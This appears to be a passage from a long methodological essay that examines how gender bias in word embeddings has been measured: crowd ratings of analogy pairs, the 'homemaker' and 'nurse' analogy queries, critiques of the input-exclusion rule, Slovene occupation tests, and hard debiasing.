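One of the two "nonsensical" headings is probably a misprint for "appropriate". Otherwise, the researchers counted a pair as appropriate whenever a worker left "nonsensical" blank. That would mean all ten workers called skirts:shorts nonsensical and nine of them also called it a stereotype, which is hard to believe. The votes also don't fit very well with the paper's question, whether a pair makes sense as an analogy. "She is to nurse as he is to surgeon" does make sense, but only one worker called it appropriate. Most workers seem to have taken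 "appropriate" to mean "acceptable".

Survey researchers have found that people answer differently when they tick boxes than when they answer yes or no to each option. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly gave university students one format or the other. Students ticked an average of 4.1 options per question, but said yes to 5.0 when they had to answer for each option. For a question about which of 12 descriptions fitted their campus, the averages were 4.4 and 6.6. Students also took about two and a half times as long over the yes/no questions, which suggests that they thought more about each option. Those who went through the tick boxes quickly tended to favour options near the top of the list.

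A blank box is also ambiguous. As Smyth and colleagues point out, it may mean that the option doesn't apply, that the person is undecided, or that they overlooked it. The 2016 table doesn't show whether a worker who left lovely:brilliant blank decided it wasn't a stereotype or skipped it.

Crowd workers who label offensive text show the same pattern. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task labeling 3,000 tweets. When both labels were on one screen and workers selected all that applied, they marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. In the versions that asked about each label separately, the figures were as high as 33.5% and 59.0%. These differences arose even though all the workers had first read definitions of both terms and could look them up again at any time, which was more guidance than the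 2016 form provided.

If the printed form is the one workers used, the tick boxes probably reduced the number of stereotype votes, while the examples may have increased it. Even a small effect could matter, because nine pairs had five stereotype votes each, and one more vote for each would have raised the headline figure from 19% to 25% with no change to the embedding. The higher figure might not be more accurate. Pew Research Center (2019) notes that earlier studies had repeatedly found more "yes" answers with separate questions than with tick boxes, but had not established which format was more accurate.

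### How far the workers agreed

The paper does not report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer beyond what chance would produce. The vote totals are enough to calculate one common measure, Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Observed agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen workers gave the same answer about the same pair. For stereotype votes it is 0.75. Because 73% of all answers were "not a stereotype", two workers voting at random in those proportions would have agreed 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

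Kappa is 0.62 for votes on whether a pair was appropriate, compared with 0.35 for votes on whether it was a stereotype, so the workers agreed much more about which pairs were appropriate than about which were stereotypes. Easy cases such as aunt:uncle, which nobody called a stereotype, account for some of the agreement on stereotypes. Among the 75 pairs that fewer than five workers considered appropriate, where the answer was less obvious, kappa for stereotype votes drops to 0.26.

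Workers can disagree even when they are careful. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of asking workers how one piece of text relates to the next. Workers who could choose labels freely agreed more, but partly because they settled on the most common labels. A version that forced a choice between options brought out rarer answers that were often valid too. The workers in 2016 may have disagreed about feminism:conservatism because the pair is open to several readings, or because some of them weren't paying attention. The approval of ma:na and suitor:takeover bid suggests that inattention was at least part of the problem.

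To separate the two explanations, we would need each worker's individual answers. The public code repository that Bolukbasi and colleagues released mentions crowd data, but the four data files it describes contain word lists and gendered word pairs, with no votes on analogies. The paper also leaves out:

- how many workers took part in total, and how many pairs each one rated
- their gender, age or any other characteristic besides being based in the United States
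- the order in which they saw the pairs
- whether the researchers checked that workers were paying attention

The most regrettable omission is the workers' gender, because the experiment was about how people see women and men, and we can't tell whether female and male workers voted differently.

### The order of the pairs

Most of these problems affect the cut-off and the middle of the list, so the results at the two ends are more reliable. If only half of all workers would call a pair a stereotype, it has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more votes, so we would expect one or two of 148 such pairs to get that many. Seven pairs did, and most of them are stereotypes that an American reader would recognise at once, such as sewing:carpentry and nurse:surgeon.

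Forty-four pairs got no stereotype votes. Seven or more workers called 39 of those pairs appropriate, and nearly all of the 39 differ in gender by definition, like niece:nephew. The other five are mostly odd matches, such as kinda:guy. Across the whole list, pairs that at least five workers called appropriate averaged 0.8 stereotype votes, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

The workers could therefore distinguish a stereotype from a difference in meaning, and the number of votes is informative even though the cut-off between five and six is arbitrary. Ranking pairs by votes, as Bolukbasi and colleagues also did, avoids the cut-off. This works for large differences. For example, midwife:doctor, with ten votes, is very probably a more widely recognised stereotype than pink:red, with three. But the ranking can't show whether giggle:chuckle, with six, is more of a stereotype than glamorous:flashy,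 with five, although only giggle:chuckle is among the 29.

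## Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker: the title example

The most quoted analogy from the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues is the one in its title, but it isn't among the published ratings. The list for the original embedding contains neither "computer programmer" nor "homemaker". The paper became one of the ten most cited from its conference, and a reader who knows only its title and the 19% figure could easily assume that crowd workers rated this analogy.

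### A different method

Bolukbasi and colleagues present the analogy as the answer to a puzzle with three given words. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to ?" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" with "homemaker". They write the result as an approximate equation:

$$\text{man} - \text{woman} \approx \text{computer programmer} - \text{homemaker}$$

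They report the same answer with the names John and Mary in place of "man" and "woman". Nissim and colleagues identify the method as 3CosAdd, and they got "homemaker" when they ran the query themselves. So a person chose "computer programmer", and the software supplied only "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues rejected this method as a way to generate pairs. The answer also depends on a rule that stops the software from returning any of the input words. Without that rule, it returns "computer programmer" again.

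The program that generated pairs for crowd workers to rate could not have produced the title analogy, because it searched only the 50,000 most frequent terms. Nissim and colleagues found that "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. Length would not have excluded the phrase, which at 19 characters is just within the limit.

"Homemaker" was in the vocabulary, so the program looked for its male counterpart. Ellis and colleagues, the Carleton students who rebuilt the method in 2022, report that it found homemaker:schoolteacher, with a score of 0.16. That pair ranks 774th, and the crowd workers saw only the top 150. Registered nurse:physician, by comparison, scores 0.32 and ranks 79th.

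A score of 0.16 is not far above what unrelated words can produce by chance. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of four words and calculated the cosine between the difference of two words and the difference of the other two. The average cosine was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the best partner the program could find for "homemaker" scored less than two standard deviations above the average for random words.

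Nissim and colleagues also ran the 2016 formula in the other direction. They removed the vocabulary limit, used "man" and "woman" as the base pair, and searched for the word that goes with "computer programmer". The result was again "schoolteacher". The formula therefore gives "schoolteacher" as both the female counterpart of "computer programmer" and the male counterpart of "homemaker". This makes sense if the gender association of "schoolteacher" lies between those of the other two words, because the formula depends only on a contrast between two words.

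Even people who had repeated the work still used the title's example. A Carleton College poster about the students' project gives "woman" and "homemaker" as the embedding's match for "man" and "computer programmer", although the project's own table pairs "homemaker" with "schoolteacher".

### The blog post

However, in the August 2016 post on Social Media Collective, one of the five researchers described the program that generated he–she pairs and listed computer programmer:homemaker among its "blatantly sexist" output. If that is accurate, the analogy came from pair generation.

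The post probably draws on an earlier run of the program. Its examples include sausages:buns and WTF:OMG, neither of which is among the 150 pairs. The filter for the full paper removed words with capital letters, so WTF:OMG could not have appeared there. The workshop paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues does include sausages:buns, and its list of 1,000 pairs also has capitalised names. They don't mention a 50,000-word limit in that paper, so "computer programmer" may have been in the vocabulary then.

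A difference in how the program removed duplicates could also have helped put "homemaker" on the workshop list. When several pairs shared a word on either side, the researchers kept only one of them for that list. Suppose "schoolteacher" was the best match for "computer programmer" but matched another word even better. The program would then have kept that other pair and dropped computer programmer:schoolteacher, and computer programmer:homemaker could have stayed on the list as the next best pair.

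This is a guess, because the researchers published only 40 of the 1,000 pairs, and this one isn't among them. The pair also may not have met the distance limit. Zhang and colleagues give the cosine between the two words as 0.50, which corresponds to a distance of 1.00, the maximum the program allowed. A small rounding error could therefore put the pair over the limit, in which case it would score zero.

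The result from Nissim and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they used "man" and "woman" where the program used "he" and "she". The writer of the post may also have added the paper's best-known example to a list of real output. The pair is absent from the one full list of ratings the researchers published, and both later attempts to match its words using the 2016 formula gave "schoolteacher".

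### The argument from similarity

Zhang and colleagues argue that the title analogy is not evidence of gender bias, whichever method produced it, because an analogy query tends to return a word similar to the one it starts from, and "homemaker" happens to be similar to "computer programmer". They don't claim that embeddings are unbiased.

They begin with the sum that 3CosAdd computes, B − A + C. Here A is "man", B is "computer programmer" and C is "woman". If C moves closer and closer to A, the two cancel out and only B remains:

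$$\lim_{C \to A}\,(B - A + C) = B$$

In the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", if A and C are similar enough, the answer D should be similar to B, whatever the relation between A and C. "Man" and "woman" are very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour in the Google News embedding. The average cosine for 100,000 random pairs of words was 0.13. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker", at 0.50, are also much more alike than most pairs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this similarity is noise, since they see no obvious linguistic relationship between the words and neither is common.

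Their simplest example is "man is to apple as woman is to ?", which the embedding completes with "apples". The software has returned the plural of "apple" because the two words are close neighbours in the embedding, so the result doesn't imply that apples are female.

To see how often this happens, they took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as apple:apples, from the Google analogy test set. For each pair x:y, they asked "man is to x as woman is to ?" and checked whether the answer was y. It was for 22% of all pairs and 76% of the plurals. Gender is irrelevant to these pairs, so the embedding returned y only because y is similar to x.

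This is a good reason to distrust any single analogy. Readers who see only the query and the answer can't tell a gender relation from a plural unless they already know what the words mean. But the 22% is a mixed result for the theory, because the software returned something else in the other 78% of cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the other word may have been similar too. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the answer was simply the nearest neighbour of x, so we can't tell how often "man" and "woman" changed the answer.

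### How far the limit reaches

The limit describes what happens as "woman" gets arbitrarily close to "man". It doesn't say how close is close enough, and a cosine of 0.77 leaves a fair distance between them:

$$\|\text{woman} - \text{man}\| = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.68$$

Two random words with a cosine of 0.13 are about 1.32 apart, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly half as long. Adding a step of that length to a vector of length 1 can turn it by as much as 43 degrees. The result still points in the general direction of "computer programmer", but so do many other words, and this limit doesn't determine which of them the software will return.

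The sum of similarities behind 3CosAdd is more informative. For any candidate word w, the score is

$$\cos(w, \text{computer programmer}) + \big[\cos(w, \text{woman}) - \cos(w, \text{man})\big]$$

The first part measures similarity, and the part in square brackets measures how far the word leans towards "woman". "Homemaker" scores 0.50 for similarity. If every other word scored lower, similarity alone would explain the answer, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If some words scored higher, "homemaker" must have come first because it leans further towards "woman" than they do.

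Zhang and colleagues do not show that "homemaker" is the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", and their figures make it unlikely. The 550 related pairs in their experiment have an average cosine of 0.62, so the 0.50 between these two terms would be rather low for nearest neighbours. Following the apple example, we would expect the nearest neighbour to be the plural, "computer programmers", or perhaps a word like "programmer".

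We can also estimate how many words are closer. The random pairs had an average of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so 0.50 is more than three standard deviations above the average. If similarities to "computer programmer" follow a bell curve with those values, about 1 word in 2,500 reaches 0.50, which is over a thousand of the embedding's 3 million terms. Bell curves often fit poorly this far from the average, so the estimate could be well off, but it would have to be a thousand times too high for "homemaker" to come first.

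The gender part of the score is usually small. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for 48,088 common words with ten different base pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053. Similarity therefore often determines the answer. When one word is much closer than the rest, as "apples" presumably is to "apple", a typical gender score of 0.05 in either direction can't change the result.

A strong lean towards the female side can lift "homemaker" above words that are closer to "computer programmer". Suppose that the closest word has a cosine of 0.62 with "computer programmer" and no lean either way. "Homemaker" then needs a lean of more than 0.12 to overtake it. Only about one word in a hundred leans that far towards the female side. Whether "homemaker" does depends on its own vector, not on the cosine between "man" and "woman".

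Swapping "man" and "woman" in the query would help to separate the two explanations. The cosine between the two words is the same in either order, so the limit argument implies the same result for "woman is to computer programmer as man is to ?" as for the original query. If the software returned something other than "homemaker" for the reversed query, the gendered words would have made a difference; otherwise, they would not have. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bolukbasi and colleagues report the result of this test.

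### Measuring "homemaker" directly

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured the gender association of individual occupations without using analogies. They projected each occupation's vector onto the direction from "he" to "she", which shows how far it points towards either word. They left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates a gender. "Homemaker" was the most female, ahead of "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian". The most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

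The software returned "homemaker", which leans further towards "she" than any other occupation the researchers tested. This is the best evidence that gender played a part in the title analogy. If noise had merely led the software to a word near "computer programmer", it would be quite a coincidence for that word to be the most female occupation. The researchers also mention that "computer programmer" is closer to "he", although it isn't among their twelve most male occupations.

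The occupations' gender leanings don't seem to be specific to one embedding. The researchers repeated the measurement with vectors learned from web pages by another method, GloVe, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.81.

Two other results from the Google News embedding fit this explanation. The query with John and Mary also gives "homemaker". 3CosMul does too, according to Nissim and colleagues, even though Levy and Goldberg designed it to stop one large similarity from deciding the answer.

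The direct measurement also has a weakness, because it used "she" and "he" while the title analogy uses "woman" and "man". Zhang and colleagues found that changing the base pair often changes which way an occupation leans. A word at the end of the scale is less likely to switch sides than one near the middle, but it could lean much less towards "woman" than towards "she".

Even a strong association between "homemaker" and women wouldn't make the title's equation accurate. In an exact analogy, both pairs of words would be the same distance apart, but the distance is about 1.00 between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" and 0.68 between "man" and "woman". The first pair must therefore differ in more than gender. The embedding associates "homemaker" with women and places it moderately close to "computer programmer", which is enough to produce the answer. This doesn't make a homemaker the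 female equivalent of a computer programmer, although the analogy seems to mean that when read as a sentence.

### Does the criticism apply to the rated pairs?

Zhang and colleagues extend their argument to pair generation, the method that produced the analogies the crowd workers did judge. They describe it as finding pairs of words whose vectors are exactly 1 apart, which would give every pair a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Since "she" and "he" are also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.61, they conclude that the method simply returns pairs of similar words.

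That misstates the 2016 condition, which allows any distance up to 1. The slip doesn't matter much for their point about similarity, because the real condition also keeps only fairly similar words. But their description omits that the program then ranks the pairs that pass by how well they line up with the step from "he" to "she".

Swapping "queen" and "king" leaves their similarity unchanged but turns a high score into an equally large negative one. If the method returned pairs only because they were similar, "king" would appear on the "she" side about half the time. In the list for the original embedding, every pair that joins a female word to its male counterpart, from queen:king to filly:colt, has the female word on the "she" side. The list also doesn't pair any singular with its own plural, which is what similarity alone produced in the apple example.

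So the argument is weaker against the rated list than against the title example. The distance limit explains why "nurse" is paired with another medical word, but not why that word is "surgeon" or why "nurse" is on the female side.

### How people complete analogies

People also rely on similarity to complete analogies, so an answer based largely on similarity may still resemble human thinking. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), asked 486 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete analogies such as "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to ?" About 30 people answered each question, and the most popular answer typically got only about half of the responses.

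The researchers then ranked every word in the Google News embedding in two ways. One ranking used the full arithmetic, B − A + C. The other used only similarity to C, the third word in the question. For the goldfish question, the second ranking was based on how close each word is to "goldfish", without considering wrenches or toolboxes.

The cruder method, ranking by similarity alone, did slightly better than the vector arithmetic. Where the two rankings disagreed about an answer that people had given, the cruder method placed it higher 53.9% of the time, or 56.8% with GloVe vectors. The arithmetic was slightly better at predicting the most popular answer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

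The title analogy fits this design if we rearrange it as "man is to woman as computer programmer is to ?", which leaves the sum unchanged. The crude method would then ignore "man" and "woman" and look for words close to "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues believe the software in effect did this. Both rankings predicted people's answers well overall. With the Google News vectors, the top-ranked word accounted for around half of the responses, which Peterson and colleagues credit more to the quality of the vectors than to the arithmetic. An answer like "homemaker" could therefore match what people would say even if the step from "man" to "woman" had contributed little.

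Peterson and colleagues recognised that workers in a hurry might fall back on similarity because it is easier to judge, so in another experiment they showed people two complete word pairs and asked how similar the relationships were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The arithmetic predicted these ratings well for pairs like farmer:tractor, where someone uses a tool, but failed for contrasts like old:young. Gender wasn't one of the ten types of relation they tested, so we don't know how well it would have predicted ratings for man:woman.

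The order of the pairs can also change the relation that people see. Workers who saw angry:smile followed by exhausted:run rated the similarity of the two relationships 4.76 on average, perhaps because anger puts people off smiling, just as exhaustion puts them off running. With exhausted:run first, the average fell to 2.36, possibly because running makes people exhausted but smiling doesn't make them angry. Vector arithmetic can't reproduce this effect, because the difference between the two vectors in each pair stays the same whichever pair comes first.

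## Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse: the answers the software could not give

Another famous analogy, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", is missing from the published ratings too, although the 2016 rating form used a version of it as an example of a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues targeted it in their critique, published in final form in June 2020 with the subtitle "Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor".

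Since the input-exclusion rule prevented the software from answering "doctor", they think it unfair to call the embedding biased for answering something else. They changed the code to allow any word as an answer and ran the well-known queries again on the Google News embedding. 3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave the same results:

| Query | 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, query words barred | Query words allowed | Pair-generation formula, 50,000 terms | All terms |
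|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

The last two columns differ only because of the vocabulary. A word paired with itself scores zero under the pair-generation formula, so "doctor" had practically no chance of appearing in either column, even without the input-exclusion rule.

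### Why "doctor" wins when it is allowed

As with the title analogy, a word's 3CosAdd score is its similarity to the occupation, here "doctor", plus its lean towards "woman" (its similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man"). "Doctor" has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, the highest possible, so every other word starts behind. To overtake it, a word w must satisfy

$$\text{lean}(w) - \text{lean}(\text{doctor}) > 1 - \cos(w, \text{doctor})$$

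When Nissim and colleagues varied the distance limit in the pair-generation formula, "nurse" became the answer as the limit rose from 0.8 to 0.9. Its distance from "doctor" must therefore lie between those values, which means a cosine of roughly 0.60 to 0.68. To be returned instead of "doctor", "nurse" would have to lean towards "woman" by at least about 0.32 more than "doctor" does. That is about six times the standard deviation of such leans among common words, so an embedding could associate nurses with women quite strongly and still return "doctor".

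"Woman" also has a similarity of 1 to itself, but it scores lower than "doctor" because the formula subtracts similarity to "man", and "man" is much closer to "woman" than to "doctor". "Man" and "woman" nearly cancel in the formula, so it returns the remaining word, "doctor".

The unrestricted software also repeats an input word in the most famous analogy. In an earlier draft, Nissim and colleagues report that it completes "man is to king as woman is to ?" with "king" and ranks "queen" second. If the answer "doctor" showed that the embedding treats male and female doctors alike, "king" would show that it doesn't distinguish kings from queens.

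### The rule and the standard test

Nissim and colleagues also repeated the Google analogy test, whose questions have undisputed answers. Averaged over the test's categories, 3CosAdd fell from 71% correct to 21% once it could return words from the question, and 3CosMul fell from 73% to 45%. In a draft, they counted every question equally, and 3CosAdd fell from 74% to 21%. The pair-generation formula got 6% right with the original restrictions and 11% without them, but Bolukbasi and colleagues hadn't designed it for such questions.

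Specialists already knew about the fall. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) had tested embeddings built from web pages and Wikipedia, and found that the word nearest to the computed point was the third word of the query 93% of the time and the second word another 5%. The first two words in these questions are usually similar, as in "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?", so their vectors largely cancel and leave a point near "scream".

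Linzen then tested how much the first two words contribute. A baseline that ignored them and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word got 70% of the plurals right. Taking the vector step away from the plural instead of toward it still got 45%. Over the whole test, though, 3CosAdd scored 60% on the same embedding, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour alone. The vector arithmetic therefore improved accuracy, but by much less than the headline score implies.

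Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on a harder test with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Without the rule, the third word was again the most likely result. They concluded that the step between the first two words is usually too small to move the result to a different word, so the method in effect looks for words near the third and succeeds when the right answer is among them. They also noticed that the rule can make a factual question impossible to answer. For example, it excludes the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" because "white" is already in the query.

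*The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) reports scores on the Google test for another public embedding, GloVe. With 300 numbers per word, GloVe scored 71.9% with the rule and 19.4% without it. With only 50 numbers per word, it scored 46.2% and 30.4%, so the smaller embedding did worse with the rule but better without it.

Schluter also questioned whether analogies should work at all. A method that places words with similar contexts close together would not obviously arrange them in parallelograms. If someone swapped the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman", both words would still be among other nationalities, but analogies about them would fail. Korchinski and colleagues later offered an answer by deriving the parallelograms from co-occurrence statistics.

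Linzen adds in a footnote that a person who understood the task would probably exclude the query words too. The rule is a sensible way to get good answers, but treating those answers as evidence about the geometry of the embedding is a problem, because the rule partly determines them.

### What an allowed "doctor" leaves open

The restricted software can't report that a word is neutral, but without the restriction it can report little else. The Google test includes a good check on this, a category of family words such as brother:sister, in which gender differs by definition. In the draft, Nissim and colleagues report 84.6% correct for this category with the restriction and 32.6% without it.

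Lifting the rule can't correct a wrong answer in this category, because the right answer is never a query word. Without the rule, the software missed about three in five of the gender pairs it had previously found, each time because a query word ranked first. We know the embedding has a gender difference between the words in those pairs, so a test that misses this many of them can't show that "doctor" has no gender bias.

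It is more informative to look at what comes after "doctor". The draft prints the first ten answers for the usual query and for the same query with "man" and "woman" exchanged:

| Rank | man is to doctor as woman is to ? | woman is to doctor as man is to ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
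| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |
| 7 | nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| 8 | obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| 9 | ob-gyn | urologist |
| 10 | midwife | Doctor |

If the gendered words made no difference, the two columns would be identical, but they share only "doctor", "doctors" and "physician". This shows fairly clearly that similarity to "doctor" can't explain both lists. The same reversal would have helped with the title analogy about the homemaker.

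The lists also weaken the argument that the rule forced a biased answer. The rule made the software return a word other than "doctor", but "doctors" and "physician" were both available. They came directly after "doctor" when the target was "man", but "gynecologist" and "nurse" ranked above them when it was "woman". The rule applied equally in both directions, so the difference came from the vectors.

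It is harder to say whether that something is a stereotype. A gynecologist is a doctor, so the answer doesn't demote anyone, and Nissim and colleagues consider it less biased than "nurse". "Gynecologist" may be in the female column because gynecologists treat women, regardless of who does the job, and "urologist" may be in the male column for a similar reason. That explanation doesn't work for "nurse" and "nurse practitioner", since nurses treat everybody. Those two answers could reflect a stereotype, the large number of women in nursing, or both. The query can't distinguish between these explanations, which is why Nissim and colleagues praise Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan for comparing the associations in embeddings with the actual numbers of women and men in each occupation.

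Nissim and colleagues state several times that word embeddings contain human biases that need attention. But they object to using analogies to detect bias, because they believe this has exaggerated some biases that may not exist and perhaps hidden others.

### Nurse, midwife or gynecologist

The answer from the pair-generation formula depends on its settings. Nissim and colleagues varied the distance limit δ and the size of the vocabulary for "man is to doctor as woman is to ?". The 2016 settings, a limit of 1.0 and 50,000 terms, give "midwife":

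| Distance limit δ | 10,000 terms | 50,000 terms | 100,000 terms | 500,000 terms or all 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

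A reader shown only the top left answer would see no bias, but the answer below it is the classic stereotype. With the two smaller vocabularies, raising the limit allows words that line up better with the step from "man" to "woman", until at 1.2 the formula returns "woman" itself, which makes a poor analogy.

A small change in the vocabulary can change the answer just as abruptly. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent term in the embedding, so a slightly higher cut-off in 2016, which would have been neither more nor less correct, would have included it. The formula would then have paired "doctor" with "gynecologist" instead of "midwife".

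The 150 rated pairs were not necessarily as unstable. Nissim and colleagues varied the settings for only one query, in which they fixed "doctor" and searched for its female counterpart. The 2016 program took each word on the "she" side and looked for its best partner on the "he" side, so "gynecologist" could have joined the list with a partner of its own without displacing midwife:doctor. The base pair also matters. When Nissim and colleagues used "he" and "she", as the 2016 program did, the formula matched "doctor" with "nurse" at both vocabulary sizes. To find out how much the 19% depends on the settings, someone would have to generate whole lists under different settings and have people rate them all.

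The formula's distance limit excludes words that are too far from the one in the query. In their draft, Nissim and colleagues mistakenly described it as excluding words that are too similar, and complained that it had skipped "magnificent" and several other harmless matches for "lovely" to arrive at "brilliant". "Brilliant" ranked higher because lovely:brilliant lined up better with the gender contrast the program was searching for. The published version describes the limit correctly and drops the complaint.

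### A language with a right answer

Nissim and colleagues want anyone who calls an answer biased to name the unbiased one, which is hard in English when the software cannot return "doctor". One candidate is "doctors", which they call "not biased at all", but it is an odd way to complete the analogy.

In Slovene, a male doctor is *zdravnik* and a female doctor is *zdravnica*, so "man is to *zdravnik* as woman is to ?" has one correct answer, and it isn't in the query. In *Primerjava slovenskih besednih vektorskih vložitev z vidika spola na analogijah poklicev* (2020), Supej, Ulčar and colleagues collected 234 such pairs of occupations and compared several Slovene embeddings by testing them on the pairs in both directions.

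The best embedding ranked the correct female form first for 76% of the male occupations, and the correct male form first for 78% of the female ones. The only word2vec embedding tested did so for 40% and 45%. These figures come from a version of the arithmetic that averages the gender difference over twelve word pairs, such as brother and sister, instead of using only the words for "man" and "woman".

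That choice could make a large difference. When the researchers used only "man" and "woman", the embedding that had done best at finding female forms put the right male form first 8% of the time, compared with 73% for the average. Treating all the grammatical endings of a word as one word raised the 8% to 61%. So most of the apparent failure came from inflection, and a researcher looking for bias could easily have mistaken it for bias.

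When an analogy has a right answer, wrong answers can be recognised. For "man is to miner as woman is to ?", the word2vec embedding's answers included the Slovene words for Barbie, witch, doll, princess and stripper. An earlier study by some of the same researchers asked "woman is to secretary as man is to ?", using the female form *tajnica*. The software returned *šef*, meaning boss, although the male form *tajnik* exists. In English, "boss" might be a debatable answer to an ambiguous question, but in Slovene it is a mistake that follows a familiar gender stereotype.

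Even so, some of these mistakes have more mundane causes. A third of the female forms were missing from the word2vec vocabulary, against about 1% of the male forms, and the software can't return a word outside its vocabulary. The gaps are uneven, because the missing words include female forms for traditionally male jobs such as carpenter and car mechanic. With fewer female occupations available, the software also kept returning the same ones. The female word for "cook" was among the first ten answers for 44 different male occupations, and "housewife" for 38. When the software searched for male counterparts of female occupations, no male word appeared more than 14 times. Supej and colleagues suspect that some words are close to very many others. "Seamstress", which another embedding offered as the female counterpart of a car mechanic, may have been one of them.

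The Slovene study also supports the defence of the restricted query. Before removing the query words, the researchers recorded how often the top answer was the occupation they had put in. The share ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the embedding and how they represented gender. Two of the embeddings came from the same text and training method, and differed only in whether each word had 100 numbers or 300. They were almost equally good at finding the correct female form (67% and 66%), but the smaller one returned the input occupation in 14% of cases and the larger one in 42%.

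The larger and smaller embeddings had learned the difference between male and female forms about equally well. But treating the answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" as evidence against bias would make the larger one look far less biased. How often an embedding returns the query word seems to depend on how close together it places similar words, which can change without affecting what it has learned about gender.

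### Choosing the query and the answer

Someone still has to decide which query to run and which answers to publish. Nearly everyone asks what "woman" is to "doctor" rather than the reverse. Small changes of wording can also make a striking result disappear. When Nissim and colleagues asked about a "programmer" instead of a "computer programmer", "homemaker" dropped from second place to 165th.

Nissim and colleagues' best-documented case of selective reporting concerns race and religion. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues (2019) extended the 2016 correction to both, and illustrated the need for it with analogies from embeddings trained on Reddit posts. In the first version of the paper, they had accidentally run their queries backwards, asking "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?" instead of "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to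 ?" The embedding had therefore linked "police" with "black", the opposite of what the title reports. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with Manzini's team.

The researchers had still found apparently biased examples by choosing from a list of top answers. A reader who expects prejudice will often find a word that fits among ten or more loosely related ones. We can't learn much about the embedding from a procedure that yields supporting evidence whichever way the question is asked.

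Manzini and colleagues corrected the direction in a second version and gave new examples. In three of the six, the word they reported was in the software's top ten answers but not first. A third version changed the examples again, and Nissim and colleagues couldn't reproduce four of the six with any of the three methods, even when they accepted any answer in the top ten. Using 3CosAdd on the same five embeddings, they found that the average position of the reported words ranged from 3rd to 7,172nd.

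The third version of *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* describes a safeguard. The researchers kept only analogies that appeared in all five embeddings, and then judged which were biased by "viewing them directly". The first step should have removed flukes, so it is hard to see how a word ranked 7,172nd survived it, unless they used a method that Nissim and colleagues didn't try. By the time the third version appeared, the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics had already shown analogies from the second in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

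The 2016 crowd experiment is much less open to this complaint. Bolukbasi and colleagues sent workers the 150 top-ranked pairs and published nearly all of them with the workers' votes, including suitor:takeover bid and other pairs that did not support their case.

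## The fall from 19% to 6% after debiasing, and the bias other tests still found

Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the vectors in the Google News embedding to remove gender stereotypes, generated pairs again, and had crowd workers rate the new top 150. The share of pairs that workers called stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%.

### How hard debiasing works

The correction, hard debiasing, starts by locating gender in the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten base pairs, including she–he, woman–man and gal–guy, and subtracted the male vector from the female one in each. All ten differences would point the same way in the toy embedding with one number for gender, but they agree only roughly in the real one, because words like "man" have other uses and each pair has its own associations. Zhang and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.5 between two of these differences, which is high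 for an embedding but still means an angle of 60 degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore calculated the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. This unit vector, g, is the gender direction.

The next step, neutralizing, removes that direction from every word held to be gender-neutral. The program subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

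$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Suppose "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8), with gender as the first number. Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching gives (0, 1).

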